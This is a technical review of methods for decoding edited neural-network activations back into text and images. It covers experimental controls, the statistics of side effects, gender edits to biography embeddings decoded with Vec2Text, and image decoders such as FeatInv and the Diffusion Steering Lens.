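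A text embedding is the network's final output, so there is no later layer to decode. Neukirch and colleagues also have almost nothing later to decode, because they use the last set of image features before the classifier averages them and picks a label. Decoding at this point can show which inputs would have activations like the edited one, but not what the network then does with the edit.

How much a decoder can recover from an activation also depends on the layer and position. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports this for inverters at layers 7 and 15 of Llama 3. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, descriptions decoded from models trained to keep a word secret mentioned the word far more often at the start of the model's reply than anywhere else. Someone who tries every layer and token after the edit will probably find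 one that gives the result they hoped for. It is better to choose the layer and position by how well the decoder reconstructs unedited activations there, and then keep to them.

### 4. Run the controls

The baseline is the no-edit reconstruction. It should go through the same editing code with the strength set to zero, which also exposes mistakes in the code. Every comparison needs this baseline, including comparisons by human judges. Avitan and colleagues used it for their perplexity scores, but their annotators compared edited decodings with the original biographies, so when the annotators found some edited texts less readable, the cause could have been the edit or the decoder.

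Random directions of equal length serve as a control here, as in behavioural tests. In a large space they are almost perpendicular to any given vector, so an edit can outperform them fairly easily. Luo and colleagues compared a steering vector with 320 random directions, which had on average 26.5% of its effect. Directions that overlapped only modestly with the vector (cosine similarity around 0.3) had 73% of its effect. Doing better than random directions therefore doesn't prove that an edit has found the one right direction for its concept.

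Equal length also doesn't guarantee an equal disturbance. For a small edit that adds a vector v with strength c, Luo and colleagues approximate the change in the model's next-token probabilities as

κ ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv,

where κ is the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and the matrix F captures how strongly those probabilities respond to each direction. If vᵀFv is 4 for one vector and 1 for another of the same length, the first needs only half the strength to cause the same disturbance. They adjusted the strength of every direction until κ was about 0.1 on neutral prompts that had nothing to do with the behaviour under test. Ferrara similarly rescaled random directions until they disrupted the output as much as the pain direction did, to within 3%.

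Random edits that match the real edit's effect on the network may still affect the decoder differently. Suppose the decoder ignores an activation's length, and the activation is (3, 4). Adding (3, 4) gives (6, 8), which decodes the same way. Adding (−4, 3), which has the same length, gives (−1, 7) and turns the activation by 45 degrees. With a decoder like this, it is worth checking that the random edits turn activations about as far as the real one does.

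Random directions may also imitate a meaningful edit poorly, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes moving activations towards random points drawn from a distribution with the same average and pattern of variation as real activations. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) proposes adding the difference between two real activations from unrelated inputs. Side effects are harder to detect against this second control because it can cause them too. Adding the difference between a nurse's and a lawyer's biography should change the decoded profession, so an edit could also change professions and still do no worse than the control.

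A control can also be too similar to the edit. Luo and colleagues built control vectors by randomly choosing which example in each training pair counted as having the concept. They expected this to remove the concept and keep everything else, but a quarter of the control vectors still had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the original. The four that outperformed the original were all above 0.8. Being outperformed by such similar vectors is weak evidence against the original, so anyone who uses this control should report how similar the control vectors are to it.

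The positive control is a real change to the input. The experimenter changes the name, title and pronouns in the biography, runs the new text through the network without editing the activations, and decodes the result. If the decoder doesn't register even this change, its failure to register the edit isn't evidence that the edit had no effect. The control also shows what a successful change of gender looks like through this decoder. If the decoder links women with nursing, it may turn some lawyers into nurses whenever the gender changes. The no-edit reconstruction and the random direction can't reveal this because they don't change the gender.

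Testing several strengths shows whether the effect grows with the edit and when the decodings become incoherent. It helps to give strength relative to the typical length of an activation at that layer, as Raj and Ferrara both do. Ferrara used 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.5 times that length. Testing negative strengths is also useful because a change specific to the concept should usually reverse when the vector does. In Luo and colleagues' work, the steering effect went from +4.2 to −3.9. If professions change equally often in both directions, general disturbance is the likelier cause.

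Neukirch and colleagues used identical random seeds for images, but these work less well with text. Once two decodings differ by a word, the same random numbers produce different words from then on. Decoding the unedited activation twice with different seeds gives a simple measure of how much change to expect from randomness alone.

Re-encoding the decoded texts or images shows how closely they match the activations they came from. The gap in similarity between conditions matters most. If similarity is 0.8 for unedited activations and 0.4 for edited ones, the decoder is failing on the edited ones, and the differences in their decodings are probably not worth interpreting. Every condition should also get the same number of decoding attempts, since the best of 64 will match better than a single try. High similarity doesn't guarantee that a decoding is meaningful, because odd text can match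 an activation too.

Finally, the people or models that judge the decodings shouldn't know which ones come from edited activations. Mixing all the conditions in random order hides most of this information, although a strong edit may produce clumsy text that gives it away. Judges can also be biased. De Schamphelaere and colleagues corrected for a judge that tends to answer yes by asking each question twice, once about the right concept and once about a concept from another item, and subtracting the second rate of "yes" answers from the first. They also had a judge read texts from an untrained copy of the model and pick the steering vector's concept from ten options. The judge was right 19.5% of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing.

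An automatic judge also needs checking against people. Luo and colleagues required their judge to reach an F1 score of 0.80 (1 is perfect) against human raters, but it reached 0.56 on questions where three human raters had agreed almost completely.

### 5. Score the target and the side effects

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher edits the embeddings of 400 biographies to flip the subject's gender, then decodes them with an inverter. The researcher also decodes the unedited embeddings, and decodes them again after adding a random vector of the same length as the edit. A judge compares every decoding with the original biography without knowing which condition it came from.

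| Compared with the original | Edited | No-edit reconstruction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender flipped | 78% | 4% | 9% |
| Profession changed | 21% | 15% | 18% |

The edit flips gender, its target, 74 percentage points more often than decoding alone and 69 points more often than a random push. Both gaps are too large to plausibly come from sampling error.

Profession is harder. The 21% is not the size of the side effect, since the decoder changes the profession in 15% of cases without any edit. The excess is 6 points. Treating the conditions as independent samples of n = 400, the 95% margin of error for a difference between two proportions p₁ and p₂ is

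1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ).

For 0.21 and 0.15, this gives 5.3 points, so the excess over the reconstruction is 6 ± 5.3 points. For 0.21 and 0.18, it gives 5.5, so the excess over the random direction is 3 ± 5.5 points.

The comparison with the reconstruction is weak evidence that this edit makes the decoded profession change more often, since the interval runs from 0.7 to 11.3 points. The comparison doesn't show that the effect is specific to gender, because any edit of that size might have done the same. That may not matter to someone who plans to use the edit, since a changed profession is a problem whatever caused it.

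Comparing the gender edit with the random edit tests whether the gender direction is tied to profession. The interval for the difference runs from −2.5 to 8.5 points, so the data don't show that the gender edit changes professions more often than the random edit, or that the two change them equally often. If the true difference were 3 points, the researcher would need about 2,700 biographies per condition for an 80% chance of detecting it. If all 400 biographies received the same random direction, the interval accounts for variation in the choice of biographies but not in the choice of direction. Another random direction might have changed 14% of professions, or 22%.

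Only the edit clearly differs from the reconstruction, but this doesn't show that only the edit has a side effect. The random direction's excess over the reconstruction is 3 ± 5.1 points, which is compatible with an effect as large as the edit's.

The researcher had set a limit of 5 points over the reconstruction. The estimate of 6 is above the limit, but the interval includes values on both sides of it, so the data don't show whether the edit exceeds it. The edit would fail under Raj's rule, which requires the whole interval to stay within the limit.

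The comparisons so far treat the conditions as independent samples, but they all use the same 400 biographies, so the researcher can compare results biography by biography. The profession changed in 84 edited decodings and 60 reconstructions. Suppose 42 biographies changed in both. Then 42 changed only with the edit and 18 only without it, and the margin of error for paired data shrinks from 5.3 to about 3.7 points, which makes the 6-point excess much more secure. With enough overlap, the 3-point difference from the random direction could become clear too. Ferrara's analysis pairs trials in this way. Using the same seeds across conditions helps because it makes the decoder's own errors more likely to coincide.

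Counting changes can still miss what the edit did. If the decoder turns a lawyer into a judge without the edit and into a nurse with it, both count as changed, so the count shows no difference. The researcher should therefore also compare each edited decoding with the unedited reconstruction of the same input and look at which professions appear. An edit that links gender to profession would shift the professions in a consistent direction, whereas random errors would scatter them.

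Even a consistent push towards nursing could come from the decoder. To check, the researcher would rewrite the 400 biographies with female names and pronouns and decode their unedited activations. If professions changed in about 15% of them, changing the gender in the text doesn't affect the decoded profession, and the edit is probably responsible. If professions changed in about 21%, with the same drift towards nursing, the edit changed them no more than rewriting the text did. The link between women and nursing could then lie in the network or in the decoder, and these decodings wouldn't show which.

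## Turning edited text embeddings back into sentences

*A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues, 2025), the final version of the biography study, describes a real experiment much like the invented one above. It reports how human readers judged the decoded biographies and which words became more or less common. Strangely, erasing gender from women's biographies made most of them read as men's.

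### The inverter

Their decoder is a version of Vec2Text, which Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, built to show that embeddings can leak private text. It uses two language models:

1. The first model takes the target embedding e and writes a first guess at the text.
2. The encoder, the network that produced e, turns this guess into an embedding ê.
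3. The second model, the corrector, takes e, ê, the difference e − ê and the words of the guess, and writes a new guess.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until ê is close enough to e or the computing budget runs out.

One test sentence was about Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess described him as an artist born on 11 August 1974 in Erlangen, and its embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the target. The second guess had the right occupation and year but gave his birthday as 18 August and his birthplace as "Egeland". Its similarity was already 0.99, so a very close match can still contain errors like these. The third guess was correct except for a comma, and the fourth was exact.

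Exact recovery depends mostly on re-encoding each guess. On 32-token passages from Wikipedia, the corrector recovered 52% exactly after 50 rounds, while a version without ê as an input recovered 4.2%. Keeping several candidate texts in each round raised the figure to 92%. The embeddings came from GTR-base, the encoder Avitan and colleagues also used. Longer texts are much harder to recover. With an OpenAI encoder, exact recovery fell from 60.9% at about 32 tokens to 8% at about 81. Avitan and colleagues trained their inverter on 64-token texts and don't report how often it recovers one exactly.

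Morris and colleagues also tested adding a little random noise to each embedding. Search results based on the noisy embeddings were about 2% worse, but the inverter's BLEU score, which measures overlapping word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100, fell to 13% of its original value. So a change that barely affects how well an embedding works for search can still ruin the decoded text. Some of the rewording after a gender edit could also come from the inverter's sensitivity to small changes, although noise alters every direction at once and a gender edit may not.

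### Three edits to gender

LEACE erases a concept. In the notation of *LEACE* (2023), it computes

h − W⁺PW(h − μ),

where μ is the average embedding. W rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction without correlations, P picks out the part that correlates with gender, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. This is the erasing formula from before, with the average in place of zero. For a two-valued concept it removes at most one direction.

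Suppose the first number in an embedding averages 3 for men and −1 for women, the groups are equally large, and the second number is unrelated to gender or to the first number. LEACE then sets the first number to 1 for everyone, so (5, 4) becomes (1, 4), and both groups have the same average embedding. *LEACE* proves that equal averages are exactly the condition under which no linear classifier trained by minimising a standard (convex) loss can do better than one that ignores the embedding.

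Gender information can remain despite this guarantee. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still help predict someone's group when the group averages are equal. If three men score −1, −1 and 2 and three women all score 0, both averages are 0, but guessing "man" for every score below −0.5 and "woman" otherwise is right five times out of six. An inverter is a non-linear network, so it may recover even more gender information.

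MiMiC turns one group into the other. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, derived it as the smallest edit of its kind that gives the edited group the other group's average and pattern of variation. With a single number, it is

f(h) = μ′ + (σ′/σ)(h − μ),

where μ and σ are the average and spread of the original group, and μ′ and σ′ those of the target group. If men's scores have a spread of 2 and women's a spread of 1, a man at 5 is one spread above the men's average, so MiMiC moves him to 0, one spread above the women's. In many dimensions, a symmetric matrix W with WΣW = Σ′ replaces the ratio σ′/σ, where Σ and Σ′ record how the numbers in each group vary together. If we match only the averages, the smallest edit is the difference-of-means steering vector.

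MiMiC+ moves the embedding further in the same direction by adding α(μ′ − μ), with α = 2. (The published formula has the opposite sign, which would push the embedding back towards the original gender, but the results fit only the version given here.) MiMiC moves the average man from 3 to −1, where the average woman is. MiMiC+ then moves him to −9, which is past the average woman by twice the original gap between them. Few real biographies are likely to have embeddings that far out.

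### How readers judged the results

The biographies come from a public dataset that labels each one with a gender and one of 28 professions. Avitan and colleagues trained the inverter first on general passages and then on biographies. Five native English speakers judged whether the subject of each text was male, female or unclear. The table gives percentages for the original biographies and the decoded edits, based on 100 judgements of each.

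| Biographies and edit | Read as male | Read as female | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female, LEACE | 11 → 66 | 85 → 26 | 4 → 8 |
| Male, LEACE | 92 → 64 | 5 → 32 | 3 → 4 |
| Female, MiMiC to male | 3 → 82 | 97 → 17 | 0 → 1 |
| Male, MiMiC to female | 90 → 9 | 10 → 86 | 0 → 5 |
| Female, MiMiC+ to male | 12 → 84 | 87 → 16 | 1 → 0 |
| Male, MiMiC+ to female | 91 → 9 | 9 → 88 | 0 → 3 |

MiMiC changes the gender that readers perceive. Its scores of 82% and 86% are not far below the 85–97% of original biographies that the raters matched to their labels. MiMiC+ moves the average embedding three times as far but gains only two percentage points.

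The texts also got worse, by more than the published tests suggest. Avitan and colleagues tested whether raters preferred the original in over half of all judgements, counting "same" as not preferring it. When raters compared the grammar of female biographies with the versions MiMiC had made male, they preferred the original 37 times and the edit 6 times, and saw no difference 57 times. The test gives p = 1.00, and Avitan and colleagues conclude that grammar didn't suffer. But raters chose the original in 86% of the 43 judgements where they had a preference. They also preferred the original's grammar for the other five edits, although by smaller margins.

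### Why erased biographies read as male

LEACE moves the embeddings in the first row of the table towards "male", but it moves those in the second row the other way, with male biographies going from 92% male to 64%. After erasure the two groups are 2 points apart, with a margin of error of about 13, so readers could no longer tell which biographies had been about women, which is the goal of erasure. Why both groups end up about two-thirds male, instead of evenly split or unclear, still needs explaining.

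Leftover gender information is a poor explanation, because the inverter doesn't decode women's biographies as female more often than men's. It would if it were recovering the original gender non-linearly.

The erased embeddings might really lean towards male. LEACE moves both groups to the overall average, which is closer to the larger group. Avitan and colleagues analysed 7,578 short biographies of men and 6,982 of women, an imbalance that seems too small to matter. With a 52% male share, the average in the toy example would be 1.08 instead of 1, a shift of 2% of the distance between the groups. But a text without gender wouldn't necessarily lie at the average of the two groups. If such texts had embeddings closer to the women's average, the overall average would be on the male side of neutral.

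Or the inverter may write "he" by default when the embedding doesn't indicate gender. An English biography is awkward without pronouns, and raters found the gender unclear in only 4–8% of the biographies decoded after erasure. The inverter also searches for the most likely text instead of sampling in proportion to probability, so if it gave "he" a 52% chance and "she" 48%, it could write "he" every time. A slight preference from training could therefore produce a large majority of men, while professions and other details could lead the inverter to write "she" in some biographies.

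Some of the decoded texts contradict themselves in a way that fits this explanation. In one, a woman's biography becomes "He has helped hundreds of people", but the same person is later called Diana. In another, "She focuses her practice" comes before a mention of Mr. Robinson. The edit left the name intact, and the inverter appears to have guessed the pronoun. I think the inverter's default is the more likely explanation. The published results don't settle the question, but several tests could.

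The easiest test would be to decode biographies that never mentioned gender. Avitan and colleagues already made a version of the dataset without pronouns and other gender markers, for a different purpose. If the inverter decoded two-thirds of these as men's biographies, erasure wouldn't be needed to explain the result. This test alone wouldn't show whether the preference for men came from the encoder or the inverter, since the encoder might place texts without gender markers near men's biographies.

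To test whether the skew toward men comes from the inverter or the embeddings, one could keep the erased embeddings fixed and train two copies of the inverter, one on biographies that are 70% male and the other on biographies that are 70% female, swapping names and pronouns to get those proportions. If the share of men in the decoded texts follows the training data, the skew comes from the inverter. If about two-thirds of the people in both copies' decoded texts are still men, the embeddings probably do lean male.

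A third test needs no inverter. It encodes a "he" version and a "she" version of each biography and measures which one the erased embedding is closer to. Equal distances would count against a male lean. The same pairs can also measure the inverter's bias, by decoding points along the path from the "he" embedding to the "she" embedding and recording where the pronoun changes. An unbiased inverter should switch about halfway on average, so one that still writes "he" at 70% of the way has a strong bias toward "he".

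### Changed words and professions

Avitan and colleagues also compared word frequencies in the edited decodings and the no-edit reconstructions. Most of the largest changes are unsurprising, such as more "Ms" and "herself" after a change to female, but others relate to work. When male doctors' biographies were changed to female, "Ms" often replaced "Dr." When women's biographies were changed to male, "developer" and "managers" became more common, while "caring" and "classrooms" became rarer.

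Individual examples can be more striking. One reconstruction without an edit describes a man in Arkansas with MD credentials, but after MiMiC+ it describes a woman with registered nurse (RN) credentials. In another example, MiMiC keeps Dr. Ahn's title but changes his certification by the American Board of Pediatrics to one from a nurse practitioners' academy. MiMiC should have made the biography of a nurse called Naomi male, but the edited text still calls her "she" and replaces her master's degree in nursing with one in cardiology.

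If the decoded text changes "doctor" to "nurse", the change could come from the inverter's own associations rather than the edited embedding, as with the invented biographies. The corrector should bring the text closer to the target embedding, but the noise test shows how unreliable it can be when that embedding has been altered.

Many words in the lists also seem to be there by chance. The words that increased most when women's biographies became men's include "wallpapers" and "1003021313", along with "mr" and "him". A word needed only five occurrences to qualify, so one that went from one occurrence to five would outrank a common word that doubled. Avitan and colleagues see themes of authority and care in the lists. Some of this is probably real, but it is easy to find themes among thirty loosely related words.

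Avitan and colleagues measured how much inversion loses without any edit by training classifiers to predict people's professions from their biographies. Classifiers trained on the original biographies reached 86.42% accuracy, while those trained on reconstructions from unedited embeddings reached 81.52%. Removing gender markers from the originals lowered accuracy to 85.33%, less than a quarter of the drop caused by inversion.

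The drop of 4.9 points doesn't measure how many professions the inverter changed. Both classifiers appear to have been tested on the same original biographies, so a difference in style between reconstructed and original text could lower accuracy even if the inverter preserved every profession. The inverter may also have changed far more than 5% of professions, because a classifier can learn well from data with many scattered errors. There is no matching figure for the edited texts alone, so the edit's own effect on profession is unmeasured.

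Adding edited biographies to the originals made the classifiers fairer. The gap between genders in how reliably they recognised a profession fell from 14.27 points to 12.95 with LEACE, 12.13 with MiMiC and 10.59 with MiMiC+. Only MiMiC+ reduced the gap more than simply removing the gender markers, which brought it to 11.22. Avitan and colleagues didn't include a comparison set of originals plus reconstructions made without edits, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from extra, slightly reworded training data.

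### Later edits and newer inverters

In *MUtE*, Saillenfest (2026) decoded edited GTR embeddings of 628 biographies shorter than 32 tokens. As a positive control, which the earlier study lacked, Saillenfest also swapped the gender words in the text itself. The study compared this control with a difference-of-means shift, the MiMiC formula and a new method, MUtE, which is designed to match the other group's whole distribution, not just its average and variation. BLEU here measures overlap with the gender-swapped text.

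| Decoded embedding | Gender words that match the target | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Text with gender swapped, no edit | 98% | 78.7 |
| Difference of means | 46% | 61.0 |
| MiMiC formula | 65% | 60.5 |
| MUtE | 85% | 32.9 |
| Linear approximation of MUtE | 92% | 31.2 |

The inverter reproduces gender almost perfectly (98%) when the embedding comes from a real text, so the failures of the simpler edits must come from the edited embeddings or from how the inverter handles them. MiMiC's 65% is well below the 82–86% from human readers, but the inverters, text lengths and measures differ. Saillenfest counts every gender word, while a rater gives one verdict on the whole text. For example, one MiMiC output begins "He received her BA", which is half changed by the first measure, but a rater could label the whole biography male or female.

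Saillenfest argues that the simpler edits have high BLEU scores because they change too little, and that MUtE's lower score reflects a deeper change in meaning. The first claim is plausible, but the top row is evidence against the second. Swapping the gender in the text gets 98% of the gender words right and still scores 78.7, so changing gender doesn't require changing most of the wording. In one example, MUtE correctly changes "he" to "she" but also moves Mercyhurst College from Pennsylvania to South Carolina and invents an "Eric University". Either the edit changes much more than gender, or it produces embeddings that the inverter can't decode well.

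Newer inverters mostly extend the method to other encoders. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) adapts Vec2Text to newer commercial encoders, and *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026) pairs an encoder with its own decoder, so it needs no separate inverter. *ctELM* (2026) is closer to decoding edited embeddings, because its language model both decodes and manipulates embeddings of clinical trials.

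*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) needs no training for each new encoder. A language model extends candidate texts piece by piece, the search keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the target, and a ready-made corrector revises the result. This could independently check the LEACE result, because the search doesn't depend on an inverter trained on these biographies. However, its language model would still assign a higher probability to either "he" or "she".

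*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) tests edits to models that generate text without using an inverter. The method takes an existing sentence and infers random draws that would have led the unedited model to write it. The edited model then generates a sentence from the same draws, so any difference comes from the edit and not from chance or a decoder's mistakes. A precise edit should change very little in Wikipedia sentences unrelated to it. This is a finer test of behaviour, but it doesn't decode the edited model's activations, so it shows what the model would write and not what those activations contain.

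## Turning edited image features back into images

Decoding is most useful for image classifiers, which output only labels. But modern image generators can produce a convincing photograph from very little information, so it is hard to tell which details the decoder has filled in. Published experiments vary widely in how well they separate the effects of the edit from those of the generator.

### Drawing from another network's features

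Most of these decoders are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. During training, a program mixes a picture x with random noise ε,

x_t = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε,

where a is close to 1 for light noise and close to 0 for heavy noise, and the model has to predict ε from the mixture. Take one pixel with value 0.8, noise of −0.5 and a = 0.64. The mixture is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.34, and a model that predicts the noise correctly can recover the pixel as (0.34 + 0.3) / 0.8 = 0.8. To draw a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

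To turn a diffusion model into a decoder, researchers also give it the features h that another network computed from the original picture. They then train it to minimise

‖ε̂(x_t, t, h) − ε‖²,

where ε̂ is the predicted noise and t tells the model how heavy the noise is. The network that produced h stays frozen. When the noise is heavy, the mixture reveals little about the picture, so the model predicts better if it uses h. After training, it can draw pictures from h and fresh noise. Nothing in this formula checks that a new picture would produce the same features if it went through the original network.

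The approach goes back to *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent, 2021). Their decoder, RCDM, generates images from the 2,048 features of ResNet-50, a widely used image network. They generated many images from each set of features and treated only what the images had in common as encoded in the features, as Huang and colleagues did with strings. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) later applied the same rule to a newer network's features.

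The rule can fail in both directions. The pictures may share a detail that the decoder fills in from its training, such as grass under every dog. A detail can also vary because the decoder fails to use information that the features do contain. Bordes and colleagues saw this when they decoded the features of street-scene segmentation masks, which are flat coloured images in which each colour marks a type of object. A decoder trained on ordinary photographs reconstructed the masks badly. When they kept the same feature network and trained a new decoder on masks, the reconstructions were almost exact, which showed that the features had contained the missing information.

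Bordes and colleagues also re-encoded each decoded picture and ranked 50,000 photographs by how close their features were to the picture's. For networks trained without labels, the original photograph almost always came first, with mean ranks between 1.00 and 1.16. For a ResNet-50 trained with labels, the mean rank was 5.65. They suggest that training with labels moves the features of same-class pictures close together, so a small error can change which one is nearest.

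A good rank still doesn't mean a close match, because it requires only that no other photograph be closer. *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model* (Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues, 2025) measured the distances for a ResNet-50 trained with labels. On 200 photographs, the features of RCDM's pictures had an average squared distance of 277 from the target, compared with 71 for the nearest other real photograph. RCDM's pictures looked plausible, but by this measure, looking up a similar photograph would have been better than generating one.

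Their own decoder needs no training. At each step it estimates the finished picture, passes the estimate through the network being studied, and adjusts the next step to bring the features closer to the target. This cut the average distance to 8.6, but each picture took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor. The pictures were also often strange, and when three students rated them against the originals, none of the main objects was recognisable in 17% of the ratings. The ratings were still better than RCDM's.

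The same decoder produced an unrecognisable grey fox from features of CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. The image's features still matched the target very closely. Shirahama and colleagues take this as a sign that CLIP represents grey foxes poorly. The method could also be the cause, since people follow a network's gradients to make adversarial images, which fool the network without looking right to a person. When used to check edits, a trained decoder may therefore draw a good picture that ignores part of the edit, while one guided by gradients may match the edited features with a picture that tells a viewer little.

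An older kind of decoder makes the missing information easier to see. *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (2024) trains decoders to minimise the squared error of each pixel. If a pixel is equally likely to be 0 or 100, predicting 50 gives the lowest expected error, so details that the features don't determine tend to come out blurred. A diffusion decoder outputs either 0 or 100, and the image looks equally sharp in both cases.

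### Removing a dog and keeping its clothes

Bordes and colleagues also decoded edited features. They took a photograph of a dog wearing clothes, found the photographs with the most similar features, and noted which of the 2,048 numbers were most often non-zero in that group. Only one of the dogs in the group wore clothes. When they set those numbers to zero, the decoder produced images of various clothes with no dog and no background. When they replaced those numbers with the values from a photograph of a different dog without clothes, it produced images of that dog wearing clothes.

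Replacing numbers gives better evidence than removing them. After a removal, the decoder has to work from incomplete features, and what it draws might only reflect its defaults. But it could hardly have drawn the second dog unless the replacement numbers described it. The clothes varied from picture to picture, so the numbers left after the removal seem to have indicated that there were clothes, but not which ones.

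The same recipe had a different effect on another photograph. Zeroing the shared numbers removed the background and kept the dog, while zeroing the least common numbers changed the dog's breed and left the background alone. Because the two edits changed different things, general damage is an unlikely explanation. However, Bordes and colleagues inferred from the pictures what each group of numbers represented, and they didn't count how often the edits worked on new photographs.

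### FeatInv

Averaging an image network's features over the whole picture discards information about where things are. FeatInv, the decoder by Neukirch and colleagues, keeps this information by using the last features before averaging. In ResNet-50, these features form a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 numbers in each cell. FeatInv stretches the grid to 32 × 32, and a small network converts it into a form that the image generator can use.

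The generator is MiniSD, a small version of the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion. Neukirch and colleagues froze it and attached a ControlNet, a trainable copy of some of its layers whose outputs are added to those of the frozen ones. The added connections start at zero, so the generator initially produces the same images as before, and training gradually increases the features' influence. The text prompt is always the same request for a high-quality, professional image. They trained for three passes through the ImageNet photograph collection.

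They then decoded 10,000 test photographs, ten from each ImageNet class, and re-encoded the results. The table gives the median cosine similarity between the original and re-encoded features, compared cell by cell. It also gives the share of pictures for which the network's top label for the original was among its top five for the decoded version. "Averaged" means they averaged the features over the picture before decoding. In the last column, they gave MiniSD only the class name.

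| Network | Similarity, full grid | Similarity, averaged | Top five, full grid | Top five, averaged | Top five, class name only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 87% | 47% | 89% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 0.18 | 94% | 42% | 92% |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 95% | 47% | 93% |

As the last column shows, a generator given only the class name, such as "toucan", produces images that the networks recognise about as often as FeatInv's on the top-five measure. FeatInv has to get the class from the features, so its scores show that the class came through, but not that anything else did. On the stricter test of matching the network's first choice, FeatInv beat the class-name generator for ConvNeXt (76% against 71%) and SwinV2 (81% against 72%), but was behind for ResNet-50 (63% against 68%).

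Other networks can also classify pictures decoded from one network's features. ResNet-50's top five labels included the right one for 94% of the pictures decoded from SwinV2's features and 87% of those decoded from its own. Neukirch and colleagues count this as robustness, and it does show that the pictures don't depend on the quirks of a single network. But it also means that the score mostly measures how recognisable the object is, and is weak evidence that the picture matches what ResNet-50 in particular represents.

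The cosine similarities are more informative but hard to judge. A similarity of 0.61 corresponds to an angle of about 52 degrees, which is far from a close match, and Neukirch and colleagues don't report how similar the features of two different toucan photographs would be. The figures for averaged features also look worse than they should, because a decoder without the bird's position will often draw it somewhere else, which lowers a cell-by-cell similarity score even if the bird is right.

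The averaged features reached only 42–47% on the top-five test, which misplaced objects can't explain. These networks choose their label from the averaged features, so the averages must contain enough information to determine it, but the decoder failed to use that information. Neukirch and colleagues conclude that averaged features are too coarse for many purposes, but RCDM also works from averaged features and often reconstructs a photograph closely. At least part of the failure probably comes from feeding a single list of numbers into a ControlNet, which was designed for inputs with a spatial layout. So an edit may change the features in ways that affect the network's output without changing the decoded picture.

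### Weakening one concept

Neukirch and colleagues used FeatInv to find out what a concept direction represents. A separate method had split ConvNeXt's features for one class of bird, the indigo bunting, into three concepts and a remainder:

φ = φ₁ + φ₂ + φ₃ + φ_rest.

Each concept is a group of directions rather than a single one. To examine concept 1, they kept a quarter of it and left the rest unchanged:

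φ′ = 0.25 φ₁ + φ₂ + φ₃ + φ_rest.

They decoded φ and φ′ with the same five seeds and measured how much each pixel's colour changed within each pair of images. If a pixel goes from (200, 100, 50) in red, green and blue to (170, 60, 50), the distance is √(30² + 40² + 0²) = 50. The map shows each pixel's median distance across the five seeds. Distances of 50, 48, 3, 55 and 51 give a median of 50. Distances of 60, 55, 4, 3 and 5 give a median of 5, so a change that appears in only two of the five pairs largely disappears from the map.

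In the resulting maps for four photographs, weakening one concept changed mostly the sky or background, another the bird's head and breast, and the third the branches and leaves. The match is striking, but the decoder's design makes some of it almost automatic. FeatInv ties each cell of the feature grid to one region of the picture, and the edit subtracts most where the concept is strongest, so weakening a concept that is strong in the cells covering the sky will probably change the sky. Those cells can be found without decoding anything, by measuring the length of φ₁ in each. The decoder adds a sharp outline, but the generator determines exactly where the edge of a wing goes.

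The maps are also unsuitable for finding side effects. Neukirch and colleagues rescaled each map and hid every change below about a third of the scale. If weakening "sky" also altered the bird slightly, the map would leave the bird blank. Because of the rescaling, even an edit with a tiny effect can produce a bright region. The distance also shows only where the picture changed, so only comparing the decoded pictures would show whether a blue sky turned grey or became a forest.

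Strengthening a concept worked less well than weakening it. Neukirch and colleagues suspect that the strengthened features were larger than any the decoder had seen in training. They didn't report how closely the pictures decoded from weakened features matched those features when re-encoded. They also didn't weaken random groups of directions for comparison, or test whether people who hadn't seen the maps would give the concepts the same names. The experiment shows that the method can produce sensible pictures for one class of bird, but not how often it does so or how often a meaningless edit would look just as sensible.

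### Testing pictures against what the network does

The pictures are much more convincing if we can use them to predict something about the network. Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Decoding Vision Transformers* for the attention heads of CLIP's image encoder, a transformer that treats patches of a picture as tokens. The encoder they used has 48 layers with 16 heads each. They didn't have to train a decoder because the image generator Kandinsky 2.2 already generates images from this encoder's output.

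A single head adds only a little to the residual stream, and decoding its output directly gave similar, uninformative pictures for many heads. Their method, the Diffusion Steering Lens, magnifies the contribution. They run the encoder on a real picture and on pure noise, and record the head's outputs x and x*. They then replace the output with

x* + 100 (x − x*).

If the head outputs (1, 1) for noise and (1.02, 1) for the picture, the new value is (3, 1), which makes the difference from noise 100 times larger. The method also replaces the outputs of all later layers with those from the noise run. Otherwise those layers would respond to the magnified output, and the decoded image would show their responses as well as the head's own contribution.

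*Decoding Vision Transformers* tests the lens by pasting an object, such as a flower, onto photographs and making a picture for each attention head. A vision-language model then answers whether the main subject of each picture is a flower. Switching off the heads that get a "yes", starting from the last layer, moves the encoder's output back towards its output for the original photograph. The output moves back consistently more than in 50 trials that switch off the same number of randomly chosen "no" heads in each layer. The result is close to that of a search that chooses heads by measuring their effect on the output directly. The paper's supplement repeats the test with a clock, a car, a Santa and a fence.

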